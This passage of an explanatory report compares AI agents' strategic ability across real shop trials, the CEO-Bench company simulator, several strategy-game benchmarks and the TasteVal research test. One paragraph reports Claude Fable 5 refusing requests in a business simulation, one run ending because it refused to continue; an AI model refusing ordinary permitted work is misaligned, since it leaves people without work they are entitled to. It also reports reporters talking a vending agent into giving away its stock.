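| Where to sell it | A machine already in place | A website that the agent must build |
| Customers | A formula produces sales every day | The agent must find them |
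| Time available | One simulated year | 77 hours |
| Cost of doing nothing | $2 a day | Nothing, apart from computing |

In the simulation, an agent that stocks popular drinks at reasonable prices will make sales. It can then spend the year improving its buying and pricing, with regular evidence about what works. The agents in the real trial had no such evidence until a customer bought something, and 10 of the 15 businesses, including all five of Astra's, never made a sale.

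Different models also did best in the two tests. GPT-6 Astra leads the simulation, but its successor GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in the real trial. Fable 5.2 came 12th in the simulation and made almost all of the real sales. This could be partly luck, since each model had five businesses, but it suggests that running an existing business well and getting a new one started are different skills.

The real vending machines run by Andon Labs' agents fall between the two tests, because the machine, the site and the passing customers are already there. Technews's *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026) reports that the agent running a machine at Anthropic's office at first gave goods away and turned down good deals. By the end of 2025, the best models could run such machines at a profit. Real customers can still be harder to handle than simulated ones. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*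 (2026) describes a machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock.

In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, although technews reports that they had improved with each better model. The trials have lasted for months, so the agents have had time to learn from their mistakes. But both businesses pay high rents and the wages of human staff, which could make even a well-managed shop unprofitable.

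## CEO-Bench: running a simulated software company for 500 days

Unlike a vending machine business, a new software company may have to spend heavily for months before customers cover its costs. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University, simulates such a company to measure "steering intelligence", defined as the ability to guide an organisation toward a long-term goal. In the latest results, the best of 16 models turned $1 million into $12.6 million, while a short program of fixed rules made $15.8 million. More than half of the models' runs ended in bankruptcy.

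### How the simulator works

The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells subscriptions to AI software. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 days. If the balance drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying adverts, funding research, renting server capacity and negotiating with large customers. It uses them by writing Python programs, which can also search a database of 19 tables covering data such as orders, cancellations and support tickets. It can take any number of steps before moving on to the next week. At the start of each week, the software clears the agent's history, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that the agent edits, so an agent that keeps poor notes will forget its plan.

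The market contains 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for research. Each customer has a budget and a minimum standard of quality that rises with the price. The agent never sees these numbers and has to infer them from who subscribes, who cancels and what people complain about on a simulated social network.

Customers also come to expect more from NovaMind as competitors launch better products. Each launch raises expectations by a random amount, or by more if NovaMind has recently made large general improvements, because competitors can match 20% to 50% of them at once. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy. The economy grows and shrinks too, and the agent receives economic figures only after a delay.

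### From an advert to revenue

Suppose the agent spends $750 a day advertising to one customer group through one of five channels. The money leaves its account that day. The number of people who then consider subscribing varies randomly around an average:

average new prospects per day = m × (spending × channel yield + referrals)

The channel yield is the number of prospects that each dollar brings in. It differs for every pairing of channel and customer group, and the agent can't see it. The multiplier m is the product of the company's reputation in that group, the share of the group still available, the season, the economy and a few other influences. Halving the company's reputation in a group therefore halves the value of each advertising dollar spent on that group.

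Each prospect then looks at the plans and subscribes only if one is affordable and seems good enough for its price. Customers pay every 30 days. If each pays $25 a month, the company needs 900 payments to cover a month of these adverts, not counting any spending on the product.

New subscribers also add load to the servers. If the agent hasn't rented enough capacity, quality falls and outages become more likely. Dissatisfied customers cancel on their next billing day and damage the company's reputation, which lowers m for future adverts. A campaign can therefore look successful one month and lose money the next. When sales drop, the agent faces the credit assignment problem again. While still running the company, it has to work out whether the cause was the channel, the price, an outage, a competitor or the season.

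A good strategy can look bad at first, and an agent that judges it by its early cash balance might abandon it. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent spent on customer acquisition, development and capacity.

### Sixteen models and a fixed program

The researchers ran each model three times at its highest reasoning setting. The table gives the results for ten of the 16 models.

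| Manager | Bankruptcies | Final cash in the best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | – | $15,756,408 | 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,126 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $70,620 | 414 |
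| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $43,598 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 | 401 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | $0 | 136 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 36 |

Only Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with. Nine other models completed at least one run but lost most of their money, and four went bankrupt every time. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 avoided bankruptcy in all three runs, but even their best runs lost between 63% and 96% of the starting cash.

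Ranking models by their best run makes the leaders look more dependable than they are. Sol's other two companies failed around day 190. The survival averages imply that Fable 5's failed company lasted until day 385 and Opus 4.8's until day 134. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, Sol averaged $3.8 million and Fable 5 averaged at most $8.4 million.

These models are unlikely to have been trained on CEO-Bench itself, which was new in June 2026, though they may have been trained on other business simulations. The table predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do much better. Scores have risen quickly from one Claude model to the next, with best runs of about $71,000 for Opus 4.7, $2.4 million for Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million for Fable 5.

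### Why the June results were higher

Press reports in June gave a very different ranking. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* put the rule-based program fourth, behind three models. *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives the full June figures, which the next table compares with the revised ones.

| Manager | Best run, June | Best run, revised |
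|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47,148,164 | $12,630,078 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27,777,568 | $2,399,209 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21,297,707 | $33,260 |
| Rule-based program | $15,756,408 | $15,756,408 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $417,918 | $365,346 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $389,959 | $70,620 |

The program's score is the same to the dollar, so the parts of the simulator that it uses probably didn't change. The models' survival times did change, which means the researchers ran the agents again and didn't just recalculate the old scores. All eight models that had finished a run with some cash in June had less in the revised results, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

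A change to the agents' harness could have lowered their scores, as could a change to features that the program never touches, such as market research, discounts and sales to large companies. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

The June result for Fable 5 also depended partly on Opus 4.8, which handled some of the requests that Fable 5 refused in two of its three runs. According to Chen and colleagues, the other run stopped because Fable 5 refused to continue.

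GPT-5.5 had the most extreme fall. Its balance reached $6.58 million at one point in the new runs, but its highest final balance was $33,000. The order of the leading models, and whether any of them beats the program, evidently depends on details of the set-up. Most models were weak regardless of those details, as 10 of 13 failed to keep their starting cash in June and 13 of 16 failed to in the revised results.

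### What the program knew in advance

The program sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month, never changes the prices, and targets one customer group throughout. Every day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for that group and $200 on general improvements, and from day 20 it spends another $750 on adverts. It bases support spending on the number of subscribers, adjusts server capacity once a week, and stops all optional spending if its cash falls to $100,000. The plan was bold, because the program would have reached that limit in about four months if nobody had subscribed, but it worked.

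But the researchers had found the plan by trying 24 combinations of prices, target groups, spending levels and cash limits, running each for the full 500 days, and keeping the most profitable. They used the same random seed, the number from which the simulator generates chance events, for these trials and the agents' runs. The program could also read the simulator's own table of advertising yields, so it always bought the best channel. An agent had to spend its own money to find the best channel and couldn't start again if it chose badly.

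In effect, the strategy came from the search, and the program only executed it. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that a few simple rules can replace strategic judgement. The average result of all 24 combinations would be a fairer baseline, as would the winning combination's result in a market generated from a different seed.

Even so, a simple plan that needed no complicated analysis would have earned more than any the agents came up with. The program beat every agent without changing its prices or target group, which also casts some doubt on how well CEO-Bench tests adaptation, one of the skills it is meant to measure.

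The researchers didn't test any human players, so it is unknown how well a competent manager would do. A person new to this market might also run out of money before learning what customers wanted. An idle company would be another useful comparison, because it would show how much of the weak agents' losses came from fixed costs and how much from bad decisions.

The researchers estimate that the most anyone could earn is about $2.2 billion, but this estimate doesn't fill the gap. They added up the revenue from selling to all 26 customer groups at the highest prices those groups would accept, then subtracted costs to get about $4.5 billion. They multiplied this by 0.49 to allow for delays, difficult negotiations and customers lost to unresolved problems. Nobody has demonstrated a strategy that earns anything close to $2.2 billion, and the winning program made only 0.7% of that.

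The bankruptcies are better evidence of poor strategy than the gap between the agents and the program, because they don't depend on how the researchers tuned the program. The Decoder reports that nearly all the models could write valid commands and database queries, so their decisions probably caused most of the damage. This supports the narrow view, since several of these models were excellent at coding. But the improvement from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is what the general view predicts, though extra training on business tasks could also explain it.

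### What the better agents did differently

The researchers compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three models that went bankrupt in every run: Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. They looked at three kinds of behaviour.

One measure was how well the agents found the best advertising channel for each customer group. An agent choosing among the five channels at random would put 20% of its spending into the best one. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better than this. The three weak models did worse, so they had learned nothing useful about the channels, or had learned the wrong thing.

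Each week, the agent also had to predict how much cash it would have four weeks later. Over the first four weeks of the simulation, when most companies were still in business, the two stronger models made much smaller errors. Accurate forecasts matter because a company that doesn't see a shortage coming can't cut its spending in time.

The third was planning for different outcomes. Near the end of its best run, Fable 5 wrote a program that estimated its final cash under several assumptions about how many customers would renew. In the worst case, only 40% renewed, and the agent planned to switch to a cheaper AI model and cut its running costs to a minimum. The researchers compared agents on this by counting how often each one used the word "if" in its notes. This is a crude measure, because a model can write "if" often without following the plan it describes.

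Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better on all three measures, but this doesn't show that any of these behaviours caused their profits. They are stronger models in most respects and come from the same company, so many other differences could explain their success.

How agents spent their development budgets may be more informative, because the simulator's rules explain why it should matter. Competitors copy general improvements more easily than improvements for particular customer groups, so an agent that improved the product for everybody lost much of its advantage at the next launch. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups, Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20 spent only 11%. The winning program spent 97%.

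The stronger agents still had very different strategies. Fable 5 kept a fairly small customer base until the end and went on revising its plans. Sol grew fastest, then gradually let its customers go until it had none by day 420. Opus 4.8 also signed up many customers early, then lost them all about halfway through. CEO-Bench scores agents only on cash, so a company with no customers left can outscore one with a healthy business. A real owner could keep or sell the company after day 500, so Fable 5's customers would be worth something in addition to its cash.

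Opus 4.8's run also shows that skilled coding and good analysis don't guarantee good results. On day 231, the agent wrote a program to group about 16,000 customers who had come up for renewal by their plan and when they had joined. By its own count, 85% had already cancelled, including all 10,613 in one group of later customers. It used these figures to forecast the next week's income.

Taking many steps each week didn't prevent bankruptcy either. 金融界 reports that in the June runs, GLM 5.1 averaged 51.5 steps a week and went bankrupt every time, whereas Fable 5 averaged 15.4.

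### Too cautious or too bold

Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem. It soon settled into waiting and spending little to protect its cash. This let it survive to the end in two of its three runs, but it never built a profitable business. Each cut may have seemed prudent, but a company that starts without customers can't become profitable just by cutting costs.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgement more directly. Its benchmark is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the Princeton simulator. In each of its 13 scenarios, a model heads a company with several business units and decides how much capital to move between them. Four advisers, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, give conflicting recommendations based on different information. For example, the finance chief may know that credit is getting tighter, while the marketing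 chief sees an opportunity that will soon pass.

The model has to produce a plan that sets out which units lose funding, which gain it and how much money moves in total. A program then scores the plan out of 100, based on whether it is valid, balances the advisers' concerns, takes account of past decisions and is suitably bold for the company's condition.

| Model | Validity | Balancing advisers | Use of history | Boldness |
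|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-27B | 93 | 78 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91 | 81 | 74 | 68 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86 | 74 | 67 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82 | 69 | 65 | 63 |
| Nemotron-9B | 79 | 66 | 62 | 58 |

All five models scored highest on validity and lowest on boldness. They produced valid plans in 60 of 65 cases, so they could usually follow the rules for moving money, but were worse at judging how much to move. In some plans the models followed one adviser, and in others they defaulted to caution when the situation was unclear. This resembles the Princeton results, in which most agents issued valid commands but made poor decisions.

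Dai and colleagues also report that models which engaged more with the conflicting advice tended to act less decisively. In the table's averages, however, the models that balanced the advice better also tended to score higher on boldness. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the boldness score rewards the right amount of change rather than the largest.

The study is weak evidence about today's best agents because it used small or old models and ran each scenario only once. Oddly, Qwen-Plus scored 87 on the hardest scenarios but only 60 on the easy ones, and Nemotron-9B shows the same pattern. A few unusual cases could easily cause this, since the 13 scenarios are split between several levels of difficulty.

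The test also doesn't calculate how a plan would affect the company's profits. A plan scores well if it falls within ranges that the researchers considered acceptable, so an unusual but very profitable plan could get a low score. The model also received all four advisers' views in one prompt, so it didn't have to get information from separate agents with their own aims, who might not want to share it.

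### Shorter runs and weaker competitors

Agents also did poorly in a much shorter version of CEO-Bench, which suggests that the length of the simulation isn't the main reason they fail. The Princeton researchers cut it from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise their cash by the end. None of the models they tested finished with more than $1 million. The researchers concluded that today's models struggle to coordinate decisions even toward a short-term goal.

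Length alone probably isn't the main obstacle, then, but the test is less conclusive than it seems. Each customer can make only one or two monthly payments in 50 days, and a company that invests heavily may need longer to recover its money. Fable 5's most profitable company was well below its starting balance on day 30. The test also doesn't show how well the best possible strategy would do in 50 days. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did make a profit over 50 days in the June version, so a profit was possible at least under that version's conditions.

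The researchers also varied the strength of the competitors, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Weaker competitors generally made the task easier, and removing them made it much easier. The researchers think this suggests that the changing market is an important part of the difficulty. That may be true, but competitors also make the business less profitable by raising the quality that customers demand, so an agent would earn more without them even if it was no better at adapting. The two effects could be separated by testing agents in a market that changes as much as the one with competitors but is as profitable on average as the one without them.

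### The effect of coding harnesses

Most of the tests used a simple harness that gave every model a command line, tools for reading and editing files, and the memory file. The researchers also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and made less money than with the simple harness. The June version found the same for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, according to The Decoder.

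The researchers suspect that the instructions built into these products are responsible, because they are written for software engineering. A programmer usually wants an agent to make the requested change and stop, but the head of a company needs to keep looking for problems that nobody has mentioned. An agent told to finish the job efficiently might check a few figures, advance to the next week and miss the first signs that customers are leaving.

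If this explanation is right, some specialisation comes from the software around a model rather than from its training. The same model can make better or worse strategic decisions depending on its instructions. Poor business decisions by an agent in a coding product would then be weak evidence that the model lacks strategic ability. A company could fix this kind of specialisation by rewriting a page of instructions, which is far cheaper than training a new model.

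However, the experiment doesn't establish that the instructions were to blame. Claude Code and Codex also manage an agent's memory differently from the researchers' harness, which was designed for this simulation. In early runs, the researchers had found that two other coding harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, didn't manage context reliably enough for 500 days. Claude Code and Codex may therefore have lost important information about the company, rather than making the agent less likely to investigate it.

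The result also can't show whether training on code made the models worse at strategy, because the models had the same training under both harnesses. Removing the coding instructions didn't make the agents good managers, since even their best runs in the simple harness earned less than the fixed program. The researchers could test their explanation by adding Claude Code's instructions to their own harness and changing nothing else.

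## Learning unfamiliar strategy games

A good result on CEO-Bench could come from general strategic skill or from practice on similar business simulations, and outsiders can rarely tell which. A game that was absent from training makes this easier to judge. Training data includes a huge amount about chess, so an agent that plays a good opening may have memorised it. If the rules are new, the agent has to work out which moves matter.

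A game is strategic when early choices limit later ones. A quiz can be very hard without being strategic, because a wrong answer doesn't affect the next question. In a card game where players build their own decks, someone who picks only basic attacking cards may win the first few fights but have nothing that works against a stronger enemy later.

### How the Earthborne Rangers test works

In the board game Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, gets past creatures and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch AI built a test around it because few people know the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. Almost everything happens through text on cards, so weak vision can't be the main reason for a poor result, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Players make large decisions, such as which cards to put in the deck, as well as small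 ones every turn.

An agent plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times, starting from the beginning each time. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Only the last two playthroughs count, and the agent knows this, so it can use the first eight to experiment. It has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. When the record of play reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens, the software condenses it, so the agent has to write down any specific details it will need later.

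A high score doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything, because it may have played well from the start. Epoch therefore also runs each model with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The difference is the learning score:

learning score = best of the final two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

If a company had secretly trained its model on similar card games, both numbers would probably rise, so the learning score is harder to explain by earlier practice than the raw score. But a company could also train a model to take useful notes between attempts, as Chen, Shi and colleagues did in experiments with related tasks.

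### No improvement in July 2026

The first results favoured the view that these agents' skills are narrow. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a board game up to 30 times and showed no improvement. All scored far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. The newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

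The agents' main tactical weakness was managing fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula for a deck of 24 cards, in which f is the average fatigue per round and one further card leaves the deck each round anyway:

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + f)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
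|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The expert had almost twice as many rounds as the agents to complete objectives. Expert players use few resources to deal with threats before they pursue an objective, whereas the agents often went straight for the objective and took the damage. This was a small-scale failure to prioritise.

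The agents also explored too little. Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest, so the deck is the most important choice in a playthrough. There are 32 broad types of deck, but every model used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and at least one model never switched. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice playthroughs as quickly as it could to get to the ones that counted.

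Epoch then gave the agents a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so not knowing a good strategy explained only part of the gap. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and gave step-by-step instructions helped more. The agents seem to have had trouble turning general advice into good moves.

### Learning almost as much as people

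GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to an October update listed in Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile of one of the test's developers. Astra found a way to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best player in Epoch's human study had used the same approach, but earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it. Epoch has since banned the card to measure broader skill. The ban makes sense for a test, but noticing that one option makes most of the others unnecessary is also good strategy.

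Fifteen people took part in the human study, and Epoch AI left out two who dropped out early. Participants had varying experience of the game and used a text interface much like the agents'. The best completed all 21 objectives. Epoch now reports that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

Agents have also become better at learning from practice. Learning scores were zero or negative in July, but by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This claim seems to overlook Opus 5.5, though its large gain may have been specific to that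 one setting.

Epoch calculates human learning differently, by comparing people's final scores with those from their first two playthroughs. People knew those early attempts wouldn't count, so the method may exaggerate how much they learned and make the models' progress look smaller by comparison.

The set-up can affect scores about as much as learning does. When the software condensed the agent's history at 250,000 tokens instead of much later, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three more objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch chose not to make agents tidy their notes, because it considers good note-taking part of the skill it is testing.

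Other evidence suggests that agents are getting better at learning during a task. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which tests agents in long runs across varied tasks, found that their learning speed roughly doubled every three months across model generations. The narrow view needs to account for this improvement, but the results can't show whether it came from coding practice, office tasks or training on other games.

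### Slay the Spire and its sequel

Slay the Spire is a much better-known game in which the player fights through a tower, adds cards to a deck along the way, and has to start over after losing all their health. A card that helps in the next fight may weaken the deck later, so the player has to plan for enemies they haven't met yet. Epoch's SpireClimb test has agents operate the real video game on screen and measures the share of runs they win.

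In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the lowest difficulty. The detailed results in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) show how far the leading models still trail the best people.

| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players (estimated) |
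|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire, base | 98% | – | – |
| Slay the Spire, hardest | 17% | 20% | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2, hardest | 35% | – | 95% |

The original game is nearly ten years old and models have learned a lot about it, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra had a higher win rate there, though this doesn't mean that it plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The result does suggest that memorised advice isn't the only reason for Astra's success. But the sequel belongs to the same genre, so an agent can reuse much of what it has learned about building a good deck.

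Astra's results at the two difficulty levels of the original game also show why a single win rate can mislead. An agent can win almost every run at the base setting with a merely adequate plan, but the same agent loses five out of six runs at the hardest setting.

### ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, come without instructions. An agent sees an abstract scene and has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3 (2026)*, the paper that introduced the test, says the games avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on basic concepts. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people beat each game.

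The score depends on how efficiently an agent completes each level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. An agent that stumbles on the solution after hundreds of random actions therefore scores poorly.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
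| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The first two scores are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is genuine, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

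ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score in the standard one. Memory evidently mattered more than extra reasoning, which is another reason not to blame every failure in a long test on poor strategy.

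Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it built a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, then checked the programs' predictions against what happened. Coding skill could plausibly help in an unfamiliar field this way, since a model that can turn a new problem into a program can use the program to plan. This approach works much less well when nobody can write down the rules, as in most markets.

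The companies could not easily have trained on the hidden games, but they could have practised the format. After holding a public preview in 2025, ARC Prize released 25 public games and 342 recordings of people playing them, and a company could build thousands of similar games. Testing a commercial model also carries a small risk of leaks, because the hidden games pass through its owner's systems. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)* acknowledges this risk for the previous version of the test.

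The games are also short. People attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can discover rules and goals quickly, but it doesn't show that Astra can keep to a plan for weeks.

### Fifty generated card games

Another way to prevent memorisation is to generate new games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that creates two-player betting games with hidden cards, somewhat like poker. In one of them, players can look at an opponent's card but have a 50% chance of paying a chip for it, kings count against their holder, and the player with more chips gets an extra advantage partway through.

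Nine models played one another on 50 such games in April and May 2026, and the researchers added three newer models in September. The tournament had 40,412 matches after exclusions. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so neither benefited from better cards. The researchers estimated each model's strength in chips per game. The difference between two models' strengths is the average margin the stronger should win by.

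| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The researchers also measured how much the best move depends on what happens later, which they call temporal contingency. They simulated each possible move under many different continuations and split the variation in payoffs into parts:

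temporal contingency = variation from the interaction of move and continuation ÷ total variation

If raising beats folding by two chips whatever happens next, the interaction is zero and the player doesn't need to look ahead. But if raising wins four chips when a later round allows a card swap and loses four when it doesn't, the interaction is large.

The models differed more in games that required more looking ahead. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency, 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the third with the most. On the eight hardest games, chosen by a combined measure of complexity, the gap was 1.7 times as large as across all 50. Part of that increase came from higher stakes, and adjusting for them reduced the ratio to 1.35.

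Excluding Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, would shrink the overall gap from about 3.3 chips to 1.3. The top six models were too close to rank reliably on the hardest games. The tournament is therefore better evidence that weak models plan badly than that the top models differ much in strategic skill.

The leading models may have little room to improve on many of these games. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated perfect play for 27 of the 50 games, and the five leading models they tested broke even against it. Astra made a best possible move in 99.1% of its decisions. The hardest games are too large to solve this way, so nobody knows how close the leading models are to perfect play on those.

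Models that did better in the betting games also tended to do better in six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The rank correlation across ten models was 0.95, and it remained high after the researchers controlled for the models' positions on a general leaderboard. This suggests that strategic skill carries over between small games, but it doesn't show that training on code or office work produces that skill.

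### Togelius's objection

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, and colleagues have argued that famous AI victories in games are weak evidence of general intelligence. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case. Most of the winning systems specialised in one game, and even moving objects on the screen or changing their colours could ruin their play. Systems that plan by simulating future moves are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most video games don't provide. Language models often succeeded only with software that people had written for the particular game to interpret the screen or manage memory.

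This was a fair description of earlier systems, but it doesn't fit the latest results well. The agents in Epoch's board game wrote their own notes, and OpenAI says its harness settings for ARC-AGI-3 don't specifically target that test. The betting games didn't exist until a program generated them, so nobody could have tuned a model to each one.

Togelius and colleagues proposed that a general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without having seen it before or relying on massive simulation. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, and the best models now learn almost as much from them as people do. This brings the models close to the proposed standard in one text-based game, but doesn't show that they could do the same in a fast-moving video game.

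The objection still partly holds, because a company that trains a model on thousands of varied puzzle games may be tuning it to the genre, even if not to a single game. Togelius and colleagues also describe coding as a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback. If they are right, coding is more similar to these tests than it looks, because both reward an agent for finding a solution that the environment can confirm.

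### How far games resemble work

Strategy games share some important features with work. Players have limited resources and incomplete information, and can't undo a bad early choice. In ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers, they also have to discover the goals. But those goals already exist and stay the same until the end. A manager, by contrast, may spend a year reaching a sales target and then realise that the company should have been pursuing different customers.

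The rules are stable too, so a lesson from one playthrough still applies in the next, whereas competitors and the economy keep changing in simulated companies like CEO-Bench's. Games also give far more complete feedback than work does. Some cards may be hidden during play, but the final score covers everything the player is supposed to care about, while a company's profit this year leaves out the customers it has annoyed and the products it has neglected.

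Minecraft is less structured, since players set many of their own goals, and it is extremely familiar to language models. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in which Astra got further than any other AI system, but spent several hours growing potatoes after an exploding monster set it back. One run can't show how often this happens, but a lack of knowledge about the game is unlikely to be the cause.

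Agents can also practise more freely in a game than in a real business. An agent can lose eight playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers without lowering its score, then apply what it has learned to exactly the same situation. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are two of the three models that learn that game almost as well as people do, but both lost money in all five of the real businesses that Andon Labs had them run. Each business had a single 77-hour attempt and very few customers to learn from.

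## Choosing which experiments to run in AI research

As in a game, an AI researcher can try many ideas on the same problem and often gets a clear score for each. But as in a business, every experiment uses expensive computing time, so it matters which ones come first. In an October 2026 test, the best AI model used a fixed computing budget more efficiently than human experts did. The test separated choosing experiments from carrying them out, which makes it the most direct evidence yet that a model can prioritise well. However, the models didn't choose the problems, and AI research is close to what AI companies train them on.

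### How TasteVal separates choosing from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures only the last two. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words but can't write or run the code for them. Another agent, the Coder, carries out each experiment and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't get a better score by being a better programmer. Monitoring software checks the messages between the two, partly to make sure the Coder doesn't make research decisions.

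The eight tasks include selecting training data, improving existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that companies can't train on them, but they published one task that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score is the average error, across the nine languages, of a small model trained on that text. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher must decide whether to do that, how strictly to filter out spam, and which of these questions to test first.

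Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and can last at most 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budget and Coder as the models. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

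The main measure is the compute multiplier:

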